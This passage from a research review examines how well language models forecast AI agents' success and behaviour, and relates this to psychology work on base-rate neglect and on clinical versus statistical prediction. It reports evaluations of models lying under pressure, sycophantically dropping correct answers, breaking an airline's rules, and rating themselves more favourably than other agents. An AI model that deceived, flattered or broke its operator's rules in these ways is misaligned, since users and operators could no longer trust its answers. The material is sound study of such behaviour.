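The researchers picked those three models because they had done best, so the figures are somewhat inflated. Still, the models evidently contain information about what pupils find hard that asking the models directly doesn't reveal. The best simulators were often weaker at maths. The three Gemma models answered 72% to 83% of the questions correctly when not simulating pupils, while models that answered over 90% correctly usually simulated pupils less well. Being weaker at maths didn't guarantee good simulation, since Llama-3-8B got 81% right and was among the poorer simulators. The simulated pupils also made different mistakes from real ones. Their most common wrong answer matched the real pupils' on only 31% to 47% of questions, compared with 20% to 25% for guessing.

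Forecasting an agent's success with this method requires hundreds of attempts by a model of suitable ability, which is closer to collecting a track record than to making an estimate from reading the task.

### Asking models about themselves

One might expect an agent's own model to predict the agent's behaviour without a description of the agent. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this on nine evaluations of AI behaviour, including exam accuracy, lying under pressure, and breaking company rules while working as an airline's customer service agent. They used six small or mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each of these three with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

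Each evaluation has several conditions, and each model has a measured rate in each condition. In the sycophancy test, for example, each condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. The predictor estimates the rate for every condition. The score is the correlation (r) between estimated and measured rates, averaged over models and evaluations.

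Even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1, because chance affects the measured rates. Suppose a model's true rates average 50% across subjects, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the researchers measure each rate on 20 questions. Chance then adds a standard deviation of about 11 points, so even the true rates would have a correlation of only about 0.8 with the measured ones. Blandfort and Pawar call this limit the noise ceiling. They estimated it for each model and evaluation, and left out cases where chance made up more than half of the variation.

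| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, with its own past rates | 0.19 |
| An outside model, with the same past rates | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
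| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

The score of 0.04 is low partly because models often answered that they would never misbehave in any condition, and a constant answer scores zero. When models saw the exact questions, their answers varied more, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well as asking about the model itself. The scores were 0.28 and 0.24, a difference that could be chance. Based on the 95% interval, asking about the model itself has an advantage of at most 0.03.

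The models' answers also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as their own (0.25 against 0.27), as we would expect if the answers came from a generic picture. The larger and newer models were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the intervals are too wide to rule out a small improvement.

Past rates helped, but the model had no special ability to use its own. Claude Sonnet 4, the outside model, used them better than the model itself did. Claude Sonnet 4 might just be better at reading such records, so the researchers also had six of the models read each other's. On average, the models predicted about equally well from their own record and from another model's (0.24 against 0.25).

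The models also projected some of their own performance onto others. When researchers asked each model to predict how a named model would do on exam questions, the predictions correlated at 0.21 with the named model's results and at 0.28 with the predicting model's own. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model starts answering a question as it reads it, so its own difficulties affect the prediction. Models therefore seem to use both substitutes, and neither provides much information about the agent.

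Models gave more favourable estimates when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behaviour, they put their own rates 15 points lower when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the questions. They put their own exam accuracy 7 points higher with only a description and 2 points higher with the questions. These differences are much smaller than most of the overconfidence found on coding and terminal tasks, so more favourable self-estimates can't be its main cause. Models with only a description of the exam also underestimated their own accuracy by 8 points.

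### What models share and where they differ

A forecaster can only miss what is particular to an agent if agents differ. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much they do by comparing each model's rates with the average of the other models' rates. If r is the correlation between the two and c is the noise ceiling, the share of the real variation that is specific to the model is at most

1 − (r/c)²

For example, with a correlation of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.8, the share is 0.44. For exam accuracy, the share was about 0.04, because models largely agree on which subjects are hard. In the airline test, a simulated customer keeps demanding something the airline's rules forbid, and the score is how often the agent gives in. The share there was about 0.97, and the average behaviour of other models did not predict the agent's behaviour (correlation −0.09).

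The airline figure is very uncertain because it comes from only seven conditions per model. On the conditions the researchers used to choose their settings, the same average had a correlation of 0.32. Self-knowledge should help most where models differ most, and on this test the question about the model itself did better than the question about AI agents in general (0.11 against −0.09). But the other models' answers about themselves did better still, at 0.24. The models also saw only the start of each conversation, so they had to predict both how a long exchange would develop and how they would behave in it.

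Most of the nine evaluations measure what a model tends to do, and only exam accuracy is a pass rate in the usual sense. The results change the argument about predicting success in two ways.

One explanation is that models lack knowledge of AI systems in general, as well as of the particular agent. On exam accuracy, the average of other models' results correlated with a model's own results at 0.83. The models' predictions about themselves reached only 0.43, even though they had read the questions. Almost none of the variation between subjects was specific to one model, so the models didn't know which subjects are hard for language models in general, and the 0.40 gap can't come from ignorance of what sets one model apart.

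A correlation also ignores overall level, so two models whose scores are perfectly correlated across subjects can still differ by 30 points in every subject. On tasks of this kind, agents may differ mostly in their overall pass rate. That would explain why forecasting the overall pass rate for every task beat the models' own forecasts in the terminal and coding experiments. It would also make this part of the problem easy to fix, because a fairly short track record is enough to estimate one number. Where agents differ in which tasks they fail, as they may in long interactions with customers, a forecaster would need a much more detailed record.

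### Does a model have privileged access to itself?

One objection is that a model predicting its own success already knows the agent, because it is the agent. Philosophers say people have privileged access to their own minds when they can know things about them that no outside observer could. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) turns this idea into a test for language models: a model with privileged access should describe its own state better than another model can from the same outside information.

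Some results pass such a test. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel describe an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour. These models predicted their own behaviour better than other models that had learned from the same behaviour. Critics reply that a model predicts another better when the two are more alike, and that a model is most like itself. Lindsey reviews this dispute in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) and concludes that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but that this doesn't show that they examine their own processing.

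Other apparent successes need no inside knowledge. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input predicted the labels as well as the models did. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

Even if models have some privileged access to themselves, it may not help them predict whether an agent will succeed. Binder's models predicted features of a single response. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's internal activity while it processes a prompt may already represent the answer it is about to give, but that no single computation represents a rate over many situations. An agent's chance of success is a rate over possible runs, and it also depends on the scaffold and on what the tools return.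 Internal activity does contain some information about success, as Kale's formulas showed, but models don't make full use of it when they state probabilities.

Training can teach a model facts about itself, but an outside forecaster could learn them from the same records. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of how much more often they endorsed a behaviour when doing so meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". On new categories of question, the correlation between predicted and actual tendencies ranged from −0.17 to 0.76 before training and from 0.72 to 0.95 after. But the training also changed the tendencies themselves, and the improvement didn't carry over broadly to other evaluations.

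In tests, models have usually predicted whether their own answers would be right not much better than other capable models could. When a model forecasts a different agent's success, any privileged access it has to itself can't supply the missing facts about that agent.

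## Base-rate neglect: evaluating when asked to predict

Forecasts may also be weak because a forecaster who has facts about an agent does not use them. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people asked to predict an outcome often report how good the evidence looks instead. A forecaster who did this with agents would report how easy the task or how sound the patch looks, and neglect the base rate, which is how often the agent succeeds. Experiments on people support this explanation, though critics have narrowed its scope. Language models usually respond to a base rate when a textbook problem states one, but most of the models that made overconfident forecasts about coding tasks had no base rate to neglect.

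### Tom W.

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, described a fictional student, Tom W., as intelligent but uncreative, fond of order, prone to corny puns, and with little sympathy for other people. One group ranked nine fields by how closely Tom resembled the typical graduate student in each. A second group, 114 graduate students of psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The researchers told this group that a psychologist had written the sketch when Tom was in high school, based on projective tests, which infer personality from how someone interprets ambiguous material. A third group estimated the percentage of graduate students in each field without seeing the sketch.

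The likelihood rankings correlated 0.97 with the similarity rankings and −0.65 with the estimated percentages. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although the third group estimated that nearly three times as many students were in humanities and education (20%) as in computer science (7%).

A good enough sketch could outweigh those numbers, but it would have to fit computer science students about three times as often as the others to make the two fields equally likely. The psychology students didn't think the evidence was that good, estimating that predictions from projective tests would name the right field only 23% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that the students had judged probability by similarity, a shortcut they called representativeness.

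In a draft of *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1972) also told these students that Tom was in fact training to teach disabled children and asked them to explain his choice. Only 24% mentioned that the sketch might be inaccurate.

A follow-up used sketches of five ninth-grade boys. The researchers told one group that predictions from such sketches are right about 55% of the time, and another group that they are right about 27% of the time. The second group was less confident in its first choices (56% on average, compared with 70%), but its rankings were no closer to the base rates. For the five boys, the correlation between the average ranking and the base rates ranged from −0.35 to 0.62. For a sixth student, about whom the researchers said nothing, it was 0.74. The participants evidently knew the base rates, but largely ignored them once they had a description.

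### Engineers and lawyers

In the next experiment, Kahneman and Tversky stated the base rate. They told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and estimated the probability that each one described an engineer.

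Bayes' rule gives the correct effect of the base rate:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the description fits an engineer than a lawyer. Nobody knows this number for a given description, but it is the same for both groups, so it cancels out when we compare their odds. The odds of "engineer" should differ between the groups by a factor of (70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 5.44 for every description. If the first group gives a 50% chance that a description is of an engineer, the second should give 84%.

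The average estimates were 50% and 55%, so the odds differed by a factor of 1.2. When the researchers asked about a person without describing him, the answers were 30% and 70%, which matched the base rates. One of the five descriptions was deliberately uninformative. It said that a man called Dick was 30, married, able and well liked, which would fit either profession. Both groups gave Dick a 50% chance of being an engineer, so even a description with no useful information was enough to make them neglect the base rate.

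### Evaluating a description and predicting an outcome

The later part of the paper comes closest to addressing the difference between judging an answer and predicting success. Suppose a counsellor describes a college freshman as intelligent, self-confident, well-read, hard-working and inquisitive. We could ask someone to evaluate this description by estimating what percentage of freshmen have more impressive descriptions. Or we could ask them to predict what percentage of freshmen will get better grades than this one.

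The prediction should be closer to the middle of the class than the evaluation is. If the counsellor's description of a student is more impressive than 90% of the others, the evaluation is the 90th percentile, whether or not the counsellor was right. But the counsellor may have been wrong, and the student's grades also depend on things the description leaves out, such as health and choice of courses. A student who looks better than 90% of the class has much more room to fall below that rank than to rise above it, so the best prediction is between the 50th and 90th percentiles. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, give the limiting cases for predicting companies' profits from descriptions. If the descriptions are worthless, the forecast should be the same for every company, and if they allow perfect prediction, the forecasts should vary as widely as the profits do.

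Kahneman and Tversky ran the freshman comparison twice, each time with separate groups for evaluation and prediction. In the first version, each description was a list of five adjectives. The evaluations had an average standard deviation of 25.7 percentile points and the predictions 24.0. In the second version, the descriptions were paragraphs about the student's background and adjustment to college, and the figures were 22.2 and 21.4. Neither difference was statistically significant. If such descriptions correlated at 0.3 with later grades, the predictions should have varied only 0.3 times as much as the evaluations, with a standard deviation of about 8 in the first version.

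Their student Beyth got the same result with predictions much further into the future. Participants read seven paragraphs, each describing one practice lesson by a student teacher. Some rated the lesson, some predicted how good the teacher would be five years later, and others did both. The ratings and predictions did not differ significantly, even when the same person gave both.

Another experiment compared prediction with conversion between scales. Three groups saw the same ten percentile scores and gave a grade point average for each. The first group learned that the scores were the students' percentile ranks for grades, so they only had to convert them. The second learned that the scores came from a test of mental concentration, on which a person's score could vary greatly with mood and sleep. The third learned that the scores came from a test of humour, which predicted grades only weakly.

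| What the score measured | Average predicted grade | Standard deviation of predictions | Rise in predicted grade per percentile point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | 2.27 | 0.91 | 0.030 |
| Mental concentration | 2.35 | 0.87 | 0.029 |
| Sense of humour | 2.46 | 0.69 | 0.022 |

People predicted grades from the unreliable concentration test as if it were a record of grades. They moderated their predictions from the humour test, but only as much as a correlation of about 0.7 between humour and grades would justify. That correlation is far too high for a test they knew to be a weak predictor.

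The average prediction also rose as the evidence got weaker. Kahneman and Tversky saw this in many of their studies and called it leniency. It could matter for forecasts about agents, because a forecaster who is lenient when the evidence is poor will be overconfident as well as too extreme.

The same pattern appeared among officers who selected candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After several days of tests, the officers predicted the final grades of more than 200 successful candidates. They knew from research that their predictions correlated only 0.2 to 0.4 with the actual grades. Yet they predicted the top grades exactly as often as the school awarded them, and predicted failure less often than it occurred.

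People can also become more confident for reasons that make their predictions worse. Participants were more confident when they predicted grades from two highly correlated tests than from two uncorrelated ones, although the uncorrelated pair predicts better. If each test has a correlation of 0.4 with grades, the best combination of two uncorrelated tests has a correlation of 0.57 with grades. If the tests have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the best combination reaches only 0.42, because the second test mostly repeats the first. For the same reason, agreement between two reviews by the same model may be weak evidence.

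### The correction

A forecaster can correct an impression by moving it towards the base rate:

prediction = base rate + validity × (impression − base rate)

Suppose an agent has a pass rate of 30%, it looks 80% likely to succeed at a particular task, and the validity of such impressions is 0.3. The prediction is 0.30 + 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.45, or 45%. It would be 30% if the validity were 0 and 80% if the validity were 1.

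The formula comes from least squares, the standard method for finding the predictions with the smallest average squared error. Ganzach (2009) explains in *Coherence and correspondence in the psychological analysis of numerical predictions* that when a predictor is one standard deviation above its average, the prediction should be only r standard deviations above the average outcome, where r is the correlation between predictor and outcome. Validity is this correlation when predicting grades, but for an agent's chance of success it is easier to treat validity as a slope. A validity of 0.3 then means that the agent's actual pass rate is 3 points higher on tasks that look 10 points more promising. Someone has to estimate this slope from a track record.

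The formula also assumes that impressions are right on average, but an overconfident forecaster's impressions are too high. Suppose tasks look 70% likely to succeed on average, but the agent passes only 30%. The corrected forecasts would average 42%, which is still too high. The forecaster should instead compare each impression with the average impression, which gives 0.30 + 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.70) = 0.33 for the task that looks 80% likely to succeed.

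For a single agent, the correction doesn't change the order of the forecasts (unless validity is 0), so the AUROC stays the same and only the Brier score and calibration improve. With several agents, the correction can also improve the order, because it lowers forecasts for weak agents and raises them for strong ones.

The formula is based on regression to the mean, the tendency of cases that are extreme on one measurement to be less extreme on the next. In the earlier example, half of the tasks have a pass rate of 0.7 and half have 0.3. If an agent solves a task once, the task has a 0.7 probability of being one of the easier ones, so the chance of a second success is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The formula gives the same answer. The impression is 1 because the first run succeeded, and the base rate is 0.5. The validity is the correlation between two runs of the same task, which equals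 the share of the variance that lies between tasks, 0.04/0.25 = 0.16. The prediction is therefore 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.58.

One run is much more informative about the next when tasks differ more in how often the agent succeeds. For the coding agent that attempted 128 tasks eight times each, the pass rate was 19.5% and about 66% of the variance in outcomes was between tasks. The formula then gives a 73% chance of success on another attempt at the same task after one success, and 7% after one failure.

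People find regression to the mean hard to recognise. An excellent flight manoeuvre is partly luck, so a trainee's next one is likely to be worse whatever the instructor says. Kahneman and Tversky describe flight instructors who noticed that trainees usually did worse after praise for an excellent manoeuvre, and concluded that praise was harmful. None of the psychology students who considered this claim suggested regression as the cause of the decline. Similarly, a developer who rewrites an agent's instructions after an unusually bad run will probably see an improvement even if the new instructions are no better.

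### A fallible judge needs the base rate too

A judge that can't check an answer for certain needs to know the agent's pass rate, as in the earlier example of patches that look right. Suppose a more accurate judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the agent's pass rate is 22%, the probability that a passed answer is right is

0.22 × 0.9 / (0.22 × 0.9 + 0.78 × 0.3) = 0.198 / 0.432 = 46%

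For an agent with a pass rate of 80%, the same calculation gives 92%. The base rate matters just as much when the judge rejects an answer.

| Agent's pass rate | Passed answers that are right | Rejected answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 46% | 4% |
| 80% | 92% | 36% |

A "pass" from this judge always multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.9/0.3 = 3, so the final odds depend on the starting odds. Reading "this judge passes 90% of right answers" as "90% of the answers it passes are right" is a mistake, and for the weaker agent it makes a pass look nearly twice as reliable as it is.

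The judge's error rates may also change with the agent, since judges tend to accept a larger share of broken patches when a strong agent wrote them. If this judge passed 50% of the stronger agent's wrong answers instead of 30%, a pass would be right 88% of the time. That is still far better than 46%, because the difference in base rates is large.

Doctors face the same calculation. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* reports that many surgeons neglected base rates, to varying degrees, when answering clinical scenarios. In one scenario, a patient has a 5% chance of a fractured scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. The scan detects 85% of fractures and correctly clears 75% of unbroken bones. After a positive scan, the chance of a fracture is only about 15%.

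Only an infallible judge can ignore the base rate. A judge that runs a complete and reliable set of tests comes close, because it passes almost no wrong answers, so an answer that passes is very likely correct whichever agent wrote it. A judge that only reads the patch, like the overconfident reviewers described earlier, is much less reliable and still needs the base rate.

### How far people really ignore base rates

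The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that participants in the engineer experiment were only told that the descriptions were drawn at random. If they doubted this, they had good reason to give the stated proportions less weight. In a 1988 study, he and two colleagues had participants draw the descriptions from an urn themselves, and the answers were closer to Bayes' rule than to representativeness.

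Gigerenzer also argued that people reason better with counts than with probabilities, and *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, cites evidence that counts reduce base-rate neglect in both people and models. The judge's "pass" is easier to interpret when the results are given as counts. Of 1,000 answers from the weaker agent, 220 are right, and the judge passes 198 of them. The other 780 are wrong, and the judge passes 234 of those. So 198 of the 432 passed answers are right.

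These results show that base-rate neglect depends on how people encounter the problem. The findings help a forecaster only if someone has counted the agent's successes and presented the counts this way. A forecaster can also have good reason to doubt random sampling, because the tasks in a benchmark may not resemble the agent's next task. It is then unclear which base rate to use.

In a 1996 review, Jonathan Koehler went further and argued that the evidence doesn't show people routinely ignoring base rates. He concluded that people almost always use base rates to some degree, and use them more when they have learned them from experience or when the other evidence is weak. Kahneman and Tversky's figures are consistent with this, since the small difference between 50% and 55% was statistically significant.

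A much larger repeat of the experiment supports Koehler. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) included the engineer problem in a survey of 2,058 people in the US. Their average estimates were 52% with the low base rate and 68% with the high one, so the odds differed by a factor of about 2. On a log-odds scale, the difference between estimates was about 40% of what Bayes' rule requires, compared with about 12% in 1973. The 40% and 12% are rough because they come from group averages. "Neglect" is too strong for the newer result, though people still gave the base rate too little weight.

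The experiments that compared evaluation with prediction don't depend on a stated base rate or a random draw, so those two objections mostly don't apply to them. A better criticism is that the participants had no chance to learn. Ganzach reviews experiments in which people made many predictions and saw the outcome after each. At first their predictions were about as extreme as the evidence or more so, but with experience they moved towards the correct slope. This happened in conditions designed to encourage representativeness, such as presenting the evidence as percentile scores. Kahneman and Tversky also used percentiles, so their participants' predictions may have matched the evidence more closely than people's predictions usually do.

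People learned fairly specific lessons in these experiments. In one, participants who had learned to moderate their predictions of grades did not moderate their predictions of salaries. Feedback on one kind of agent or task may therefore not carry over to another.

Predictions can also be too moderate. Ganzach describes a model in which people average several pieces of evidence when they should add them up. Suppose two independent and equally useful predictors together fully determine an outcome, and one is 1 standard deviation above average while the other is 2. The correct prediction is 2.13 standard deviations above average, but averaging gives 1.5. So the rule that predictions should be less extreme than impressions applies to an impression of all the evidence together, not to each piece.

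### Language models and stated base rates

Tests of language models on textbook problems give mixed results, but the more capable models usually do well. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked 12 models ten classic questions about beliefs, including one on base-rate neglect, and collected 100 answers to each. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, while its predecessor did so on only two. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each did so on eight. But *CogBias* cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. All of these models are now old.

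Some models make the opposite mistake and rely too heavily on the base rate. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026), six models answered the engineer problem while imitating people from Toubia's survey. All six gave lower probabilities when the group had fewer engineers. Three of them often repeated the stated base rate, which is right when the description is uninformative but ignores useful evidence when it isn't. The problem is famous, so models may have learned that the base rate is the "trick" without learning how to combine it with evidence. A model that always predicted an agent's overall pass rate would be well calibrated, but its predictions wouldn't distinguish one task from another.

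A model can also score well on a problem that doesn't test whether it uses the base rate. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, learned that one of the two had performed surgery, and estimated again. Their answers were close to what Bayes' rule gives from their own figures. But in at least 99% of trials they estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. On that assumption, whoever performed the surgery must be the doctor, whatever the base rate. The models therefore drew the right conclusion from decisive evidence, which is much easier than weighing a base rate against weak evidence.

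The same models rated a person as less competent and less moral when that person used base rates the way the models had, and they did so more strongly than human participants did. The problem involves a gender stereotype, so this result may not apply to statistics about software agents.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured the weight of prior information more directly, though the prior was the model's own initial opinion. They recorded how probable a model found various answers to an arithmetic problem, then showed it an answer from a tool or a user. In simplified form, their model is

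log odds after = weight × log odds before + strength of the new evidence

Bayes' rule gives the prior a weight of 1. For the nine models measured on arithmetic, the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model initially favours its own answer over another by 9 to 1, and new evidence favours the other by 3 to 1. The model should still favour its own answer by 3 to 1. With a weight of 0.4, it would slightly favour the other answer.

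This resembles base-rate neglect, and the weights are in the same range as the 40% in Toubia's survey. It suggests that a model's prior beliefs can lose influence when it is given new information, such as a plausible patch. It doesn't show that models would underweight a pass rate written in the prompt, which they can read and use in a calculation.

*On the Psychology of Prediction* also raises the question of whether a model answers differently when asked to predict instead of evaluate. *Judge AI* (2026) includes such a test, in which GPT acted as an appeal judge and decided whether to uphold a lower court's ruling. The share of rulings it upheld differed from that of human judges by 21 percentage points on average. When the researchers asked it to predict how many federal judges would uphold the ruling, the difference was 23 points. GPT predicted lower rates of upholding than its own, so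 it was not just repeating its verdicts, but predicting did not bring it closer to the human judges.

### When nobody supplies the base rate

A model that hasn't seen an agent's results may greatly overestimate the agent's chance of success, either because it ignores base rates or because it doesn't know the agent's success rate. Only the first problem is base-rate neglect. Telling the model to use base rates could fix that problem but not the second.

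Instructions to use base rates have improved models' forecasts very little. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models, using 100 questions about events in late 2024. One prompt told the model to start from how often similar events had happened and then adjust for the details of the case. Average Brier scores were about 0.21, and in the main analysis this prompt improved them by 0.011, which could be due to chance. In a simpler analysis, the improvement was 0.016 and statistically significant. A prompt that asked for frequencies did about as well.

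Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning made the Brier score worse by 0.030. It also produced the most extreme forecasts of any prompt, averaging 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain question. Bayes' rule helps only if its inputs are good, and a model that invents a likelihood ratio may become more certain without any new evidence. In a second study, which added two reasoning models, combining the base-rate prompt with other successful prompts did not produce a significant improvement.

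The models in these tests had to recall the base rates themselves. That may work for elections or bankruptcies, which people have written about for decades, but it can't work for the pass rate of a new agent whose results nobody has published. Supplying a base rate doesn't always help either. Murphy found that broad base rates made some forecasts worse.

Most of the overconfident forecasts about coding tasks fit the second problem better than the first. For example, the models that forecast their success on terminal tasks were given only the task description. We would expect forecasts as high as theirs from a model that reports how manageable each task looks, but also from one that estimates its chance of success without any information about its own record.

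The experiment with nine coding contracts is better evidence of neglect, because the models had their earlier results in the prompt and their forecasts stayed too high anyway. But that record was short and left out the results of any contracts the models had declined.

The design of the engineer experiment could separate the two explanations for forecasts about agents. Researchers would give a model the same task in two separate requests, one saying that the agent has a 30% pass rate on similar tasks and the other saying 70%. If a harder task lowers every agent's odds by the same factor, as in the simplest version of item response theory, the odds in the two forecasts should differ by a factor of at least 5.44. A much smaller difference would mean that the model neglects a base rate it has, while a difference of about the right size would mean that it can use one and that the overconfident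 forecasters mainly lacked the number.

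## Clinical and statistical prediction, of people and of AI agents

A forecaster may know an agent's pass rate, read the task carefully and still forecast badly, because it also has to decide how much weight to give each fact. Psychologists have compared two ways of doing this for almost a century. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the information informally, while in statistical prediction, a fixed rule or formula combines it. For predictions about people, the formula has nearly always done as well as the person or better, often with less information. If the same is true for agents, a language model's knowledge may be more useful as input to a formula than as the basis for its own estimate. Researchers have built good formulas of this kind, but apparently nobody has yet compared them fairly with a model's own forecasts.

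### Meehl's question

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked how to combine information about a person into a prediction, and he kept that question separate from how the information was gathered. A parole board, for example, might have a prisoner's age, criminal record and test scores, along with an interviewer's notes. A prediction is clinical if an expert combines these facts by judgment and statistical if a formula combines them. Either method can use both kinds of information, since an expert can consider a test score, and a formula can use an interviewer's impression once someone has recorded it as a rating.

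Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe what they believe was the first comparison of clinical and statistical prediction. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons. His formula just counted how many of 21 facts about a prisoner were favourable and how many were unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the formula at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

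In a 1943 study, Theodore Sarbin compared how accurately college counsellors and an equation predicted students' grades. The equation used only two numbers, a student's high school record and aptitude score. The counsellors had both numbers, plus other tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as accurately as the equation did, and men's grades less accurately.

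Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia best illustrates Meehl's distinction. Its formula combined 30 ratings from patients' histories and psychiatric examinations, many of them impressions of the kind psychiatrists form in their daily work. Wittman chose the weights by judgment, based on earlier research. The formula correctly predicted the outcome for about 81% of the 343 patients, while the psychiatric staff did so for about 45%. The formula therefore depended on clinical impressions but combined them far better than the staff did.

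### What 136 studies found

Grove and Meehl collected 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with a formula's, on outcomes that included medical diagnoses, bankruptcies and parole violations. They counted a difference as decisive if it was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies and the experts in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. Grove and four colleagues published the full analysis in 2000, with slightly different counts of 63, 8 and 65.

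If the methods were equally good, the 72 decisive studies should have split about evenly, but only eight favoured the experts, and those eight had nothing obvious in common. A lack of information can't explain why the experts lost, because they had all the information the formulas had, and in most studies they had more. But nearly half of the studies were ties, so the formula's advantage is often small. Grove and Meehl count these ties in the formula's favour because a formula usually costs less.

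Training and experience made little difference to how experts compared with the formula. In the 2000 analysis, experts did worse relative to the formula when they had interview data. An interview may leave a strong impression that people weigh too heavily, as participants in the engineer experiment did with the useless description of Dick.

In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues repeated the comparison for hiring and university admissions, using 25 samples from 17 studies. The table shows how strongly each kind of prediction correlated with the outcome.

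| Outcome | Formula | Informal judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| College grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

If predictions and performance both follow bell curves, the first row means that the formula will rank two randomly chosen employees correctly about 65% of the time, and informal judgment will do so about 59% of the time.

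Two of the five advantages disappear under the strictest correction for fitting a formula's weights to the same people it predicts. In one clear exception, a study of 38 students, faculty predictions correlated 0.74 with the outcome and the formula's correlated 0.54. Still, informal judgment did not come out ahead in any of the five averages, even though the experts knew the jobs and often had extra information about the applicants.

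### Crude formulas work too

The weights in a formula hardly need to be right. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), compared people with four kinds of formula that add up the same facts. The first copied a person's own weights, estimated from that person's predictions. The second used random weights, and researchers chose only whether each fact should raise or lower the prediction. The third weighted every fact equally. The fourth used regression to find the weights that best fit past outcomes, and researchers tested it on new cases.

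| What people predicted | People | Formula copied from them | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from 11 test scores | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, predicted by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, predicted by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

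Every formula beat the people on average. The last row is the weakest evidence because the admissions committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 students, all of whom had already been admitted.

Changing the weights makes little difference because it barely changes the predictions. Take two unrelated facts, X and Y, measured on the same scale. The totals 2X + Y and X + 2Y have a correlation of 0.80, although each gives double weight to a different fact. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, as related facts about a person often do, the correlation between the totals rises to 0.93.

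Regression needs enough past cases to improve on equal weights, and Dawes gives a rule of thumb of 15 to 20 cases per fact. The diagnosis study had 861 patients and 11 scores, or about 78 patients per score, and regression did much better than equal weights. The studies of grades had 90 students and ten facts, or nine students per fact, and equal weights did slightly better.

Some useful formulas are simpler still. In one study, 43 bank loan officers tried to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt and were right 74% of the time on average. Sorting the firms by their ratio of assets to liabilities was right 80% of the time. In another study, of 42 couples, subtracting how often a couple fought from how often they made love correctly classified 40 of the couples as happy or unhappy.

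A university dean objected that a formula whose predictions had a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome was no real improvement on a committee's 0.2, because "Twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that the dean was assuming someone could predict the rest of the outcome, when much of it may be chance. Chance also limits how well even a perfect forecaster can predict whether an agent will succeed.

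### Why the formula wins

Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at choosing and describing the relevant facts but bad at combining them. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and then rated how severe each case was overall. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had recorded did.

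To separate the reasons for such losses, Kuncel and colleagues use the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed. In its standard form, an expert's correlation with the outcome is

G × R × S + C × √((1 − R²)(1 − S²))

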